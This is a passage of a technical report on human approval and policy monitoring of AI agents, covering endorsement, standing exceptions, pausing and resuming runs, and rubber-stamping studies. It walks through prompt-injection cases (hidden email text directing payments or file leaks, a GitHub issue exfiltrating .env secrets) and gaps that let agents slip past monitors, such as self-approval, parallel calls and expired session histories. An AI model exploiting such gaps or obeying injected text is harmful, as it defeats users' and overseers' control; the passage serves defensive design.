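The combined rule is a "forbid" with an exception, whereas the printed trade rule is a "permit". The difference matters when several rules are in force, because Dogwood allows a call if any permit applies and no forbid does. Another rule in the same AWS post permits any trade within 30 seconds of a price lookup. If the bank installed both printed rules, the price rule would allow an unapproved $30,000 trade made within that time. A forbid would prevent this because it overrides every permit.

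### Who can produce the approval, and how fast the agent can spend it

The printed trade rule tests whether the approve_trade tool received the status "approved" as an input, and inputs come from whoever calls the tool. The AWS post doesn't include approve_trade in its list of the agent's tools or explain who calls it. If the agent can call it, the agent can approve its own trades. The share-sale and refund rules instead test an output, which the tool returns after someone has answered the request.

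A compliance officer can't supply the approval by calling the approval tool from their own account. AgentCore identifies a session by the session ID together with the user's identity, so the officer's call would belong to a different session and would not appear in the agent's history. The agent has to call a tool that forwards the question to the officer and returns the answer. Someone also has to make sure this tool can't return "approved" without a real answer from the right person.

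Parallel calls cause another problem. InfoQ describes three simultaneous $2,000 transfers that all pass a $5,000 cap because the rule adds up completed transfers and none has completed yet. One-time approvals that end on completion appear to have the same gap. If the agent submits a second large trade before the first has finished, the approval still counts as unused for both. Processing authorisations one at a time doesn't help, because the gateway can authorise the second trade while the first is still running. The author can't fix this by replacing "response" with "request" in the rule either, because the rule would then match each trade's own request and block it. The combined rule limits the damage to duplicates of the approved order, and a trading system that accepts each order_id only once would stop those too.

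Checking the syntax won't find most of these errors. The printed trade rule tests the history in the same expression as the price comparison, while the examples in AWS's documentation keep such tests in separate blocks, so anyone copying the rule should run it through Dogwood's validator. But a valid rule can still do the opposite of what its author intended. One rule in the same post is meant to stop the agent trading after 15 minutes without contact from the adviser. As printed, it permits trades only when there has been no contact in that time. AgentCore's LOG_ONLY mode, which records what a rule would decide without enforcing it, is a good way to find such mistakes.

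### Ten approvals or one endorsement

One-time approvals become tiresome when many actions depend on the same text. Kolluri and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to complete a to-do list that arrived by email. Each of the list's ten items needs a tool that runs only in a trusted context. The email is harmless, but it is labeled untrusted because it came from outside.

| | Approving each action | Endorsing the email |
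|---|---|---|
| When the agent opens the email | the context becomes untrusted | the user answers one request, and the context stays trusted |
| While it completes the ten items | ten requests | no requests |
| What the user has examined by the end | ten exact calls | one email |

Endorsement saves n − 1 requests if n restricted actions follow. It saves nothing if only one follows, and adds a needless request if none do. On AgentDojo tasks that depended on the contents of untrusted data, being able to choose whether to ask for endorsement helped Prudentia reduce the human-in-the-loop load by a factor of up to 2.5. Those runs contained no attacks, so the figure doesn't measure how often people endorse something harmful.

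The main risk is that the user endorses actions they have not seen. Suppose the email contains an eleventh instruction, in small white text at the bottom, to pay an invoice to an unfamiliar account. With separate approvals, the user would get an eleventh request showing the payment and the account. After an endorsement, the agent makes the payment without asking. Even if the email contains nothing malicious, the agent may misunderstand item seven and delete the wrong calendar entry without giving the user a chance to catch the mistake.

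Endorsement can also release private data, which the word "trusted" doesn't suggest. In the tests by Kolluri and colleagues, a tool that sends data out could run if either of two conditions held:

- the agent decided on the call in a trusted context
- every recipient had permission to read the data

The idea is that a user may have good reasons to send private data to someone new, but an attacker should not be able to make the agent do so. Once the user endorses the email, however, the context counts as trusted, and the agent can send private files to people who aren't among the files' permitted readers. If the hidden instruction were to send the files instead of money, the monitor would allow it.

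What an endorsement permits depends on the rule. In the GitHub attack, endorsing the stranger's issue would not allow the agent to post the comment, because the rule for the comment tool checks only confidentiality and the context would still be private. Microsoft's narrower rule blocks a post only when the context is both untrusted and private, so the same endorsement would allow the agent to post the passwords. A request for endorsement should therefore list the kinds of action that the endorsement would allow, including whether the agent could send private data.

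Prudentia asks for an endorsement when the agent opens the content, before the context's label has changed. Endorsing content later is harder. If the agent has read two untrusted emails and the user endorses one, the context must remain untrusted because of the other. A monitor that stores only the joined label can't determine whether another untrusted source remains. It has to store each item's label so that it can change one and recompute the join.

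A narrower endorsement would reduce these risks. A system could show the user Prudentia's list of planned calls and apply the endorsement only to those tools. For the to-do list, that might clear calendar entries and file edits but still require approval for payments. The user could also endorse the ten extracted items instead of the whole email, which would leave the hidden text untrusted.

Kolluri and colleagues deliberately gave Prudentia no equivalent option for declassification. They argue that whether to release private information depends heavily on the situation, so a person should decide for each call. For example, Priya might agree that Marco may see one regional total today from the sales preview she sent to Alex, but labeling the preview public would let the agent send every figure in it to anyone. The right decision depends on who receives the data and when, so Priya can't make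 it just by reading the preview carefully.

If the preview's label lists permitted readers, Priya could add Marco to the list without making the preview public. That still allows much more than approving one message, since the agent could then send Marco any part of the preview at any time.

### Standing exceptions in practice

People create very broad exceptions when a product makes it easy. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a request, and this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 5% had allowed any shell command. Another 43% had allowed a program such as Python or Node, which is nearly as broad because these programs run whatever code the agent gives them. Even if those two percentages refer only to users who had written a rule, almost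 a quarter of all active users had in effect turned off approval for shell commands.

Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The figure doesn't show how many had clicked "don't ask again", which creates a lasting exception. Auto mode now ignores rules broad enough to let an agent run any code, but they stay in the user's settings and take effect again when the user switches to another mode.

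These exceptions match the text of a command, regardless of what the agent did earlier. If a similar exception overrode a history-dependent rule, it could remove the rule's protection entirely. For example, a maintainer might click "don't ask again" on a harmless Python script that posts a comment. A later Python script could then post the contents of .env without approval.

Yan's experiment with a simulated day of 18 actions tested whether people do better when they set standing rules before the agent starts. It compared three groups totaling 113 people. The first group decided on every action. In the second, a language model reviewed each action and referred the doubtful ones to the participant. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

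| Group | People | Overreaching actions blocked | Requests per person | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142.1 s |
| Automated review | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120.0 s |
| Own standing rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 128.8 s |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than individual decisions (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between standing rules and automated review was 14.5 points, but it was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. Standing rules reduced the number of requests, but writing the rules took time, and the saving in total time was too uncertain to rely on.

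Most of the rules left decisions to be made during the task. Of the 140 that participants wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The "ask" rules sent most of the overreaching actions back to the participants, who approved about two-thirds of those. Only 15 overreaching actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. So the weaker protection came mainly from what participants decided during the task, and the study doesn't directly show that broad exceptions are dangerous.

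Participants often had good reason to avoid a firm rule. Three of the four categories included both actions the task required and actions that went beyond it, so "never" could stop useful work. In the fourth category, private information, every action in the simulated day was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without stopping useful work. Even so, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for this category, probably because they could not know in advance what would happen that day.

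Yan later recruited extra people for the standing-rules group only, which weakens the random assignment. The result was similar among participants recruited before that, with standing rules blocking 25.0 points less overreach than individual decisions. The groups also differed in more than who wrote the rules, so we can't tell from the study why people with standing rules approved so much.

None of these rules depended on the agent's past steps. "Sending information" covered both a message made from public text and one made from a private file, so the participant had to give the same answer for both. A rule that also depended on where the data came from might be easier to decide in advance, though the study did not test this. Yan suggests narrower rules in general. If a user keeps approving messages to the same person, the system could propose an exception for that recipient and keep asking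 about new ones.

Categories also work only if tools are sorted into them correctly. Yan built a language-model classifier to do this, although participants in the study used fixed categories. In a simulated test, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to the forbidden category. An exception for a category would also cover any tool that the classifier put there by mistake.

### Choosing scope, expiry and revocation

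A one-time approval should be the default, because it requires the approver to predict the least. Broader answers need a specific reason and tighter limits:

| | One-time approval | Endorsement | Standing exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it when | the action is irreversible, or few actions need approval | several actions depend on one text that the approver can read in full | the same harmless case keeps triggering the rule |
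| Who decides | someone with authority over the action | someone able to judge the source | whoever is responsible for the rule |
| What it covers | the exact call, recipient and file contents | this version of the text, this task and the listed tools | a named agent, tool, recipient and source of data |
| When it ends | when the action runs, any detail changes or a short deadline passes | when the task ends or the text changes | on a review date, or when the tool or the rule changes |

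An approval request should not include a button for granting a standing exception. The person answering wants to get on with the task and has seen only one case, while the exception will apply to many others. In AgentCore, granting an exception during a task would also erase the record of what the agent had done and which approvals it had received. According to AWS, adding or changing a rule about past events ends every open session that such rules apply to, and each new session starts with an empty history.

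When an exception is justified, its author should write it into the rule it limits. In Dogwood, this is the only way to make an exception to a "forbid", because a separate permit can't override the "forbid". It also lets reviewers see the exception and the restriction together.

An approval is simple to revoke before the action has run. The documentation on AWS's site includes a rule that permits a transfer only if a confirmation has occurred recently and no invalidating event has followed it. An approval rule can use the same pattern, permitting the trade if, since the adviser said yes, no trade for that order has been completed and the approval has not been withdrawn. Once the trade has run, withdrawing the approval has no effect, and someone has to try to reverse the trade itself.

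Revoking an endorsement takes more work. By the time the user notices the hidden instruction, the agent may have copied parts of the email into notes, files and its own context, all with a trusted label. The monitor has to restore the email's old label and apply it to everything made from the email, which is possible only if it has recorded what each item was made from. The user also needs a list of the actions that ran because of the endorsement. For a standing exception, that list may cover months of tasks, so the monitor should record the exception's name with every action allowed under it.

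The maintainer of the GitHub project might face this choice over thank-you comments, which trigger a request whenever the agent has read a private file. Approving them one at a time is safe, but soon becomes annoying. Endorsement would not help, because the private label triggers the rule. Declassifying the files would allow their contents into any later comment, and exempting all comments would have allowed the original attack.

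A narrow exception could allow the agent, for the next 90 days, to post any of four fixed messages regardless of what it has read. The attacker's comment would match none of the four, so it would still trigger an approval request. Each choice among the four messages can reveal at most two bits about the private files, but those bits add up over repeated comments, so the exception should also limit the number of comments per task.

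## Pausing the task and resuming it after the decision

An approver may answer in seconds or not until the next morning. The system has to save the unfinished task until then and resume it without losing or repeating any steps. Prices, files and rules can change during the wait, so an action that was acceptable when the agent proposed it may no longer be acceptable when someone approves it.

### Saving a run and loading it again

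The Agents SDK, OpenAI's library for building agents, treats every approval in the same way. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the run doesn't call the tool but returns a list of pending requests and a saved state. The program around the agent adds the person's answers to that state and continues the same run from it. For a wait of any length, the whole process looks like this:

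1. The monitor stops the proposed call, and the system gives the approval request an identifier.
2. The system writes the request and the state of the run to a database.
3. The process running the agent exits, which frees its computing resources.
4. The approver answers, and the system uses the identifier to find the saved run.
5. A new process, possibly on another machine, loads the run, attaches the answer to the pending call and continues.

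LangGraph, a similar library from LangChain, finds the saved run by its thread ID. A program that resumes with a new thread ID gets an empty run instead of the paused one.

Identifiers also match answers to requests. OpenAI's *휴먼인더루프 (HITL)*, a Korean edition of its developer guide, explains that the SDK ties an ordinary approval to the ID of one call. An approver can therefore settle some requests while others stay open. LangGraph uses IDs for requests from parallel branches, but if a single node (one step of the program) pauses several times, LangGraph matches the answers by their order. If the code skips or reorders a pause when it runs again, an answer can be matched to the wrong request.

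Under a history-dependent rule, the system must save the monitor's state as well as the agent's conversation. Suppose the agent in the GitHub attack pauses after reading .env, and the system saves only the conversation. The resumed agent still has the passwords in its context, but a monitor that restarts from scratch labels that context "trusted, public" and lets the agent post them. The saved run also needs the same protection as the trace because it contains the same passwords.

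OpenAI recommends storing a version marker with each paused run. If a developer changes the agent's instructions or tools during the wait, the system can load the run with the matching version of the code.

### How long people take to answer

Little has been published on how long approvals take. The closest figures come from SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington collection of sessions with the coding agents Claude and Codex. The median gap before a new message from the user is about 86 seconds, but one gap in ten lasts more than about 15 minutes, one in a hundred lasts more than about 11 hours, and the longest lasted about 31 days. Most of these messages are new instructions rather than answers to approval requests, so approvals could be faster or slower.

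Another analysis by SyFI TraceLab covers 338,000 tool calls by Codex. These calls took 598.6 hours, including 129.7 hours when the tools weren't running. Those 129.7 hours include any waiting for approval, along with start-up and scheduling delays. This extra time was at most about 10 seconds for 99% of the calls, so very few can have involved a long wait for a person. The data don't identify which calls needed approval, so they can't show how long people took to respond when the agent did ask.

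A task with more approval requests is more likely to include a long wait. If approvals took as long as these user messages and each wait were independent, a task with five requests would have a 41% chance of at least one wait of more than 15 minutes (1 − 0.9⁵). A long wait can also make resuming more expensive, because the model provider may have discarded its cached copy of the conversation and need to process it all again.

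Organisations will mostly have to collect their own figures on approval times. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists approval latency as part of the evidence that human approval works. For agents that hand over to a person only in certain cases, it also lists the time until someone acknowledges the request, the time until they have competent control, whether the system preserved its state, and what the agent did during the delay. Recording when each request was sent, opened and answered would show whether the approver was away or the decision was hard.

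### Held connections and durable workflows

The simplest way to wait is to keep the agent's process running and its connection open. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes such a wait, typically a few minutes long, when a tool requests input from the user in the middle of a call. For longer waits, Cloudflare offers durable workflows, which save their progress and can wait for months.

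| | Held connection | Durable workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Where the task waits | in a running process | in storage |
| Suitable wait | seconds or minutes | hours to months |
| If the process crashes | the task is lost unless something else saved it | a new process continues from the saved progress |
| Main difficulty | keeping the connection open | avoiding repeated steps and outdated evidence |

Vercel, a web-hosting company, warns in its guidance on approvals that neither an open web request nor a variable in a running program can reliably keep an approval request pending for several days. A durable workflow needs few resources while it waits. In the example from Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, the waiting agent uses no computing resources, and the deadline still applies if the system crashes and restarts.

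Holding the connection open is good enough when a user is watching a coding agent and can start again if something breaks. A request to a compliance officer needs a durable workflow because the answer may not come within minutes.

### When nobody answers

LangGraph waits indefinitely for a decision unless the developer sets a time limit. Cloudflare's example for expense claims sends a reminder after 4 hours and escalates to a manager after 24 hours, each time checking first that the request is still open. After 7 days, the workflow stops waiting and raises an error without processing the claim.

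If no one answers an approval request, the action is usually refused. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends refusing the action if the review times out or becomes unavailable. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for evaluating AI models, also refuses any tool call that no approver handles once approval mode is on, according to the institute's *Tool Approval*. An approver in Inspect can pass a call to the next approver in a chain. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* also allows unanswered requests to end in a safe default instead of going to a backup reviewer, and recommends monitoring the length of the queue.

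Refusing an action when its approval request times out is not always safe. If an agent has shut down a service to update it and needs approval to start it again, refusal leaves the service down. Whoever writes the rule should decide what happens on a timeout for each type of action. For the stopped service, that might mean restoring the old version.

The record should distinguish an expired request from one that a person refused. An agent that treats a timeout as an ordinary error may keep resubmitting the action and fill the queue with copies. An approver may also click "allow" just after the deadline, so the system can give each request a single status, such as waiting, approved, refused, expired or withdrawn, and accept only the first change from "waiting".

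Reminders, deadlines and backup approvers are easier to keep consistent if all of an organisation's agents share them. In *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, Cheng and Cheng (2026) propose a separate approval service for this purpose. An agent sends it a structured request, the service finds the right person and a way to contact them, and the agent continues when the answer comes back.

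### Working while the request waits

While it waits for a decision, the agent may be able to do other parts of its task. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that can send questions to the same person. Each agent is missing some information, and in each period it can search for that information or do work that doesn't require it. It can also send the person a question and keep searching or working while it waits. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. If the agent finds the answer first, it withdraws the question.

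Suppose the information is in the records with probability p, and one search finds it with probability α if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

If p and α are both 0.5, this chance falls from 25% to 17% after one failure and 10% after two, so the agent should soon stop searching and ask. In the model, an agent with plenty of other work can also be better off asking sooner, because the person can answer while it works.

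An agent can search for a missing fact, such as who belongs to a chat channel, but it can't get permission that way. For a true approval, p is therefore zero, and the agent gains nothing by delaying the request. If none of the waiting agents has other work to do, the person should ideally start with the request whose delay would do the most harm, regardless of which came first.

If an agent keeps working while it waits for approval, it adds steps to the trace that can affect history-dependent rules. An agent waiting for approval to email report.csv must not edit that file. If it reads a confidential document during the wait, a monitor with one label for the whole context may block the approved email, even though the agent wrote it before reading the document. The system can prevent both problems by freezing the pending call and its inputs and storing the label they had when the agent proposed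 the call. If the agent finds an acceptable alternative, such as sending totals, it should withdraw the request so that the original file can't be sent if approval arrives late.

People can use the wait too, by supervising other agents, but most users of OpenAI's Codex don't yet work this way. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) found that in one week in June 2026, 67.4% of organisational users and 63.9% of individual users never had two agents working at once. Among users at OpenAI, only 10.7% never did, and 28.6% had five or more working at once at some point.

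### An approved trade with an old price

One of the rules for the private bank described by AWS allows a trade only if the agent has looked up a market price within the past 30 seconds. Another requires an adviser's approval for large trades. Together they cause trouble if the adviser takes 12 minutes to answer:

| Time | Event | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The agent looks up the price of stock A. | $100.00 per share |
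| 10:00:05 | It proposes to buy 300 shares for $30,000. | The task pauses for approval. |
| 10:12:05 | The adviser approves. | The task resumes. |
| 10:12:06 | The agent submits the approved trade. | Refused, because the price is over 12 minutes old |
| 10:12:08 | The agent looks up the price again. | $101.50 per share |
| 10:12:09 | It proposes the same purchase for $30,450. | Depends on what the adviser approved |

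The refused attempt doesn't use up the approval, but the adviser approved a purchase at $100.00. If the approval covers only that price, the system has to send a new request. The new price will also be too old by the time the adviser answers, and the cycle can repeat for as long as the price keeps moving.

Even if the approver opened each request immediately, the price would often expire before they decided, because people who saw the full evidence in the user study by Hossain and colleagues usually took more than 30 seconds. Extending the limit to 15 minutes would let the trade through, but then the rule would no longer protect the bank from trading on old prices.

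A better solution is to have the adviser approve a range, such as "buy 300 shares of A at no more than $102.00 each, before 10:30". The agent looks up the price after the approval and can complete the purchase at $101.50 without asking again. At $102.50, it would have to send a new request. Traders call an order with a maximum price a limit order, and the trading system can enforce the limit even if the price moves again after the lookup.

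The timeline assumes that the price rule can block a trade that another rule permits. As AWS prints it, it can't, because it is a permit and not a forbid, so the gateway would allow the approved trade at 10:12:06 despite the old price. The price rule also accepts a recent lookup for any stock. In simplified notation, a version that works would be:

```
forbid execute_trade
unless get_market_price for this stock has completed within 30s
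```

Other evidence can expire during the same wait. The bank's agent may rebalance a portfolio only within five minutes of loading it, and may load it only within five minutes of retrieving the client's profile. After 12 minutes, the agent has to retrieve the profile again and then reload the portfolio. If the new holdings differ from those the adviser saw, the adviser needs to see the new plan.

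### Checks on resumption

LangChain advises developers to read prices, stock levels and policies again after a long pause and before making any change. An approval settles whether a person accepts the action they saw, so the system still has to check that the action and its circumstances match what they saw:

| What to check | A change during the wait | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The answer belongs to an open request | The adviser answers after the deadline. | Ignore the answer. |
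| The action is the one the approver saw | Someone edits report.csv. | Send a new request. |
| The current rules allow it | The bank has banned trading in stock A. | Refuse. |
| The approver still has the authority | The adviser no longer handles this client. | Ask the new adviser. |
| The facts behind the decision still hold | A new member joins the chat channel. | Look them up again, and ask again if the answer matters. |
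| The monitor still has the earlier steps | The session has expired. | Restore the history before continuing. |
| The action has not already run | Another process has resumed the same task. | Return the stored result. |

Hossain and colleagues bind each approval to the arguments the person reviewed and check again if those change. For an email attachment, binding the approval to the file name isn't enough, since someone can replace the contents without changing the name. The system should store a fingerprint of the file when it sends the approval request and compare it with the file's current fingerprint just before sending the email.

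Slow checks should run first and the price lookup last, because anything checked early can change before the action runs.

### Avoiding a second execution

Resuming can repeat steps the agent has already completed. LangGraph reruns the whole node from the beginning rather than continuing from the line where it paused. If a node creates an order and then pauses for approval, it will create a second order when the approver answers. In the LangChain forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, developers describe splitting such nodes in two so that the earlier work runs only once. LangChain recommends putting changes, such as creating an order, after the pause or in a separate node. Any change that must come before the pause should be idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once.

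In Cloudflare's Code Mode, an agent writes code that calls tools. Code Mode also runs the code again after an approval, but it takes the results of completed calls from a stored log and executes only the approved call and whatever follows it.

A crash just after the action can also cause a duplicate. Suppose the trading system completes the purchase, but the agent's process fails before saving the result. The saved run still shows the trade as pending, so a new process will submit it again. A trading system that rejects repeated order IDs will block the duplicate only if both attempts use the same ID. The agent's code should therefore create the ID before the pause and save it with the run, rather than create a new one each time it resumes.

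The approval record doesn't show whether the action ran. Inspect can supervise outside agents that execute their own tool calls, but it records only that it permitted their calls. An approved call may never run, because refusing another call in the same model response cancels them all. The resuming process therefore has to check the trading system to find out whether a trade happened. When the approval happens in another system, LangChain recommends saving the job's identifier before the pause and checking the job's status on return. If the job is still waiting for approval, the agent should pause again instead of submitting a second job.

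### When the wait outlasts the history

AgentCore, the AWS service that enforces the bank's rules, lets a rule look back at most 24 hours and automatically deletes older events. According to AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation*, a session also expires after 24 hours without activity. Occasional calls during a long wait will keep the session open, but they won't preserve events older than 24 hours.

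A new session ID starts an empty history. According to the AWS documentation, a program that resumes the task without a session ID gets an error if temporal rules are in force. In AWS's post about the bank, however, the gateway generates an ID.

The effect of a missing event depends on the type of rule:

| Rule | Example | Result when the earlier event is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Requires an earlier event | deploy software only after running the tests | refuses, even if the tests passed |
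| Forbids an action after an event | send nothing outside after reading patient records | may allow the message |
| Accepts each approval once | trade only with an unused approval | refuses, because the approval is missing too |
| Limits a total | at most three transfers per session | starts counting from zero |

AWS's documentation uses the deployment, patient-record and transfer rules as examples and supports all three of these results. Its patient-record rule permits outside messages in any session that has not read those records, and a new session has not read anything. The message still needs a rule that permits it, but one will normally exist, since the agent is allowed to send messages at other times.

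The second row is the dangerous one because the agent's conversation can outlast the gateway's record of its steps. Suppose an agent reads a patient's chart at 9:00 on Monday, then pauses to ask a doctor about a prescription. The doctor answers at 10:00 on Tuesday. The system restores the full conversation, including the chart, but the gateway no longer has a record that the agent read it. The agent could then send the patient's details outside without triggering an approval request. The gateway would probably give no warning, because a request with an expired session's ID seems to start a new session under that ID.

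Changing a rule also ends open sessions, with similar consequences, but it produces a visible error. If the bank's compliance team adds or updates any temporal rule during the adviser's 12 minutes, the next request fails with a conflict error. The adviser's approval is lost with the old session, so the trade needs a new approval, which is inconvenient but safe. However, the total counted toward a $60,000 session limit also resets to zero, so an agent that had already traded $45,000 could trade almost $60,000 more.

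To prevent this, the system can discard the agent's context whenever the monitor's history is lost and restart from the user's original request. This is safe but wastes the work already done. Alternatively, the software that resumes the task can repeat the read through the gateway before the agent acts, which puts the event back into the history. That works for reading a chart but not for a transfer, because repeating it would move the money twice. Restrictions and totals that must survive longer waits should be kept somewhere that does not expire with the session, such as in the labels saved with the run.

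The simplest precaution is to make each approval request expire before the evidence it depends on does. In the hospital example, the agent would have to finish any work involving the chart before 9:00 on Tuesday, so the doctor's deadline should be somewhat earlier. Cloudflare's seven-day limit would be far too long here, even though its software can hold the task for months.

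## How often approvers pass requests without reviewing them

Pausing a task, storing it and rechecking the facts is worthwhile only if the approver examines the request, and some approvers don't. Approving a request without examining it is known as rubber-stamping. The approval record doesn't show whether this happened, because the entry is the same either way. Researchers have to detect it in other ways, such as planting a dangerous request among ordinary ones and counting how many people stop it.

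### Approval rates in Claude Code

Anthropic published the most extensive data in August 2026, when it announced that automatic review would become the default in Claude Code. Users approve 97% of the program's permission prompts, which each ask about a single action, such as running a shell command. Anthropic had earlier reported 93%. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, so nobody reviews individual actions in those sessions.

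An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that approvers are passing requests without reviewing them, since most requests are probably harmless. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 requests are dangerous and that two reviewers each approve 970. A careful reviewer might refuse the 5 dangerous requests and another 25 that are unnecessary or badly timed. An inattentive reviewer might refuse 30 at random and would most likely approve all 5 dangerous ones.

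Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents to them, which is good evidence that people read the plans. It is weak evidence that they would spot a dangerous one, because a plan covers a whole task and users can reject it simply because they prefer another design.

### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

To measure attention more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Once per session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with the verdicts of auto mode, Claude Code's automatic check, on the same commands.

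| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 (89.0%) |
| Automatic check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 (11.0%) |
| Total | 143 (13.6%) | 910 (86.4%) | 1,053 |

Anthropic published the totals for each side and the two cells where they disagreed, 800 and 6. The other numbers follow by subtraction.

The first row matters most for approval requests because a request lets a person override a block. If the check had sent each of its 937 blocks to these testers as a bare prompt, 800 of the dangerous commands would have run. The testers would also have been a weak backup, since they stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed.

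Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check's block rate stayed the same. The drop may be due to approval fatigue, but people who click quickly also get through more prompts, so the testers who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start. Fatigue within the session accounts for few of the misses, because testers also failed to block about 83% of the early commands.

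### Why other approvers might do better

The testers had less reason to be careful than many real approvers, because they worked in an environment set up for the study and would have lost nothing if a file had been deleted. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they are more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Doing so is sensible, and some testers may have done the same.

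Dangerous requests were also rare in Anthropic's experiment, where testers met only one in a whole session. They were much more common in two other studies, so participants there regularly had reason to look closely. In Yan's study, two-fifths of the actions were overreaching, and participants stopped about 60% of those when asked about every action. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, half of the requests were unsafe, and volunteers stopped 45% of those even with the most basic interface. Anthropic's result is probably a better guide than these two to long runs of routine prompts, but a worse guide to requests that a monitor sends only when it has detected a problem.

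The planted commands were local violations, meaning that a tester could have recognised each one as dangerous without knowing the agent's earlier steps. The experiment did not test cumulative violations, where the prompt would show an ordinary email or comment. People who approve plainly destructive commands would presumably approve such emails and comments at least as often.

### How good the automatic check is

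Anthropic makes the automatic check, designed the comparison and used the results to justify changing its own product. That is a reason to look for outside evidence, but not to dismiss the figures. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, accepted in August 2026 that constant confirmation requests don't keep people safe. But he pointed out that the check still missed 11% of the commands, and he asked for more independent confirmation.

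The comparison also counts only dangerous commands, so a check that refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier tests on its own staff's work partly address this problem, because the full check blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions, though it missed 17% of the actions that had actually gone beyond what the user wanted.

Two outside firms tested the check at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the check in response. The miss rate then fell from 12% to 7% across the original attacks and a set Anthropic never had access to. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The second result is weak evidence that the check works, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of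 the time on average when Anthropic's latest models ran without it.

Auto mode did much worse in an independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). The test used 128 prompts about running software systems in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target, the possible damage or the level of risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because edits to files inside the project never reach the classifier. The test dates from April 2026, before the August improvements, and used deliberately ambiguous prompts. It still shows that performance can fall sharply when the danger depends on what the user meant.

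Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The gap persisted at every level of severity.

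This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the experiment, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks and habits. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, the share of harmful ones would be lower there even if the risk were the same.

### What happens on people's own projects

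In addition to running their survey, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners in mid-2026 about their work. In the survey, 20.6% of respondents said they approve requests by default, and 33.6% said they have become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests. Some interviewees also said they almost abandoned review when they were rushing to meet deadlines.

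In the same survey, however, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. These are self-reports from volunteers, and they fit badly with the behaviour of Anthropic's testers. One possible explanation is that people who have stopped reading requests don't notice when one involves deletion, so they don't look harder at it.

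In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests (proposed code changes) on real projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviewing period to 36.8% in the second. The number of comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last. Approval of changes written by humans fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient with everyone.

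The median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues attribute this to longer queues, with less active inspection once a reviewer gets to the change. Their data can't rule out that the agents' code improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals. The shift toward approval is also much smaller than the near-universal approval of permission prompts would suggest. Judging the change is a code reviewer's job, whereas a permission prompt interrupts someone trying to do something else.

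*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts problems with user review as a cause in 105 of 290 public reports about AI agents. Of these 105, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved prompts that gave the user too little information, with six reports in both groups. The 290 reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and 205 of them come from GitHub issues. In 158 reports, an agent had caused confirmed harm, and the others describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses.

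Many users who passed requests without reviewing them had turned the requests off, because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. Those who glanced at a request and clicked "allow" were not the largest group. One user disabled an agent's delete protection so the agent could clear out duplicate files, and it later deleted 90% of the project. Too many approval requests can therefore lead users to turn them all off, including the few that matter.

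Failures of the surrounding software contributed to 218 reports and failures of the model to 168, so failures of user review were not the most common cause. Many reports were counted under more than one cause. People report accidents but not the times a user prevented one by refusing a request, so the collection can't show how often review works.

### Noticing that an agent has turned against its user

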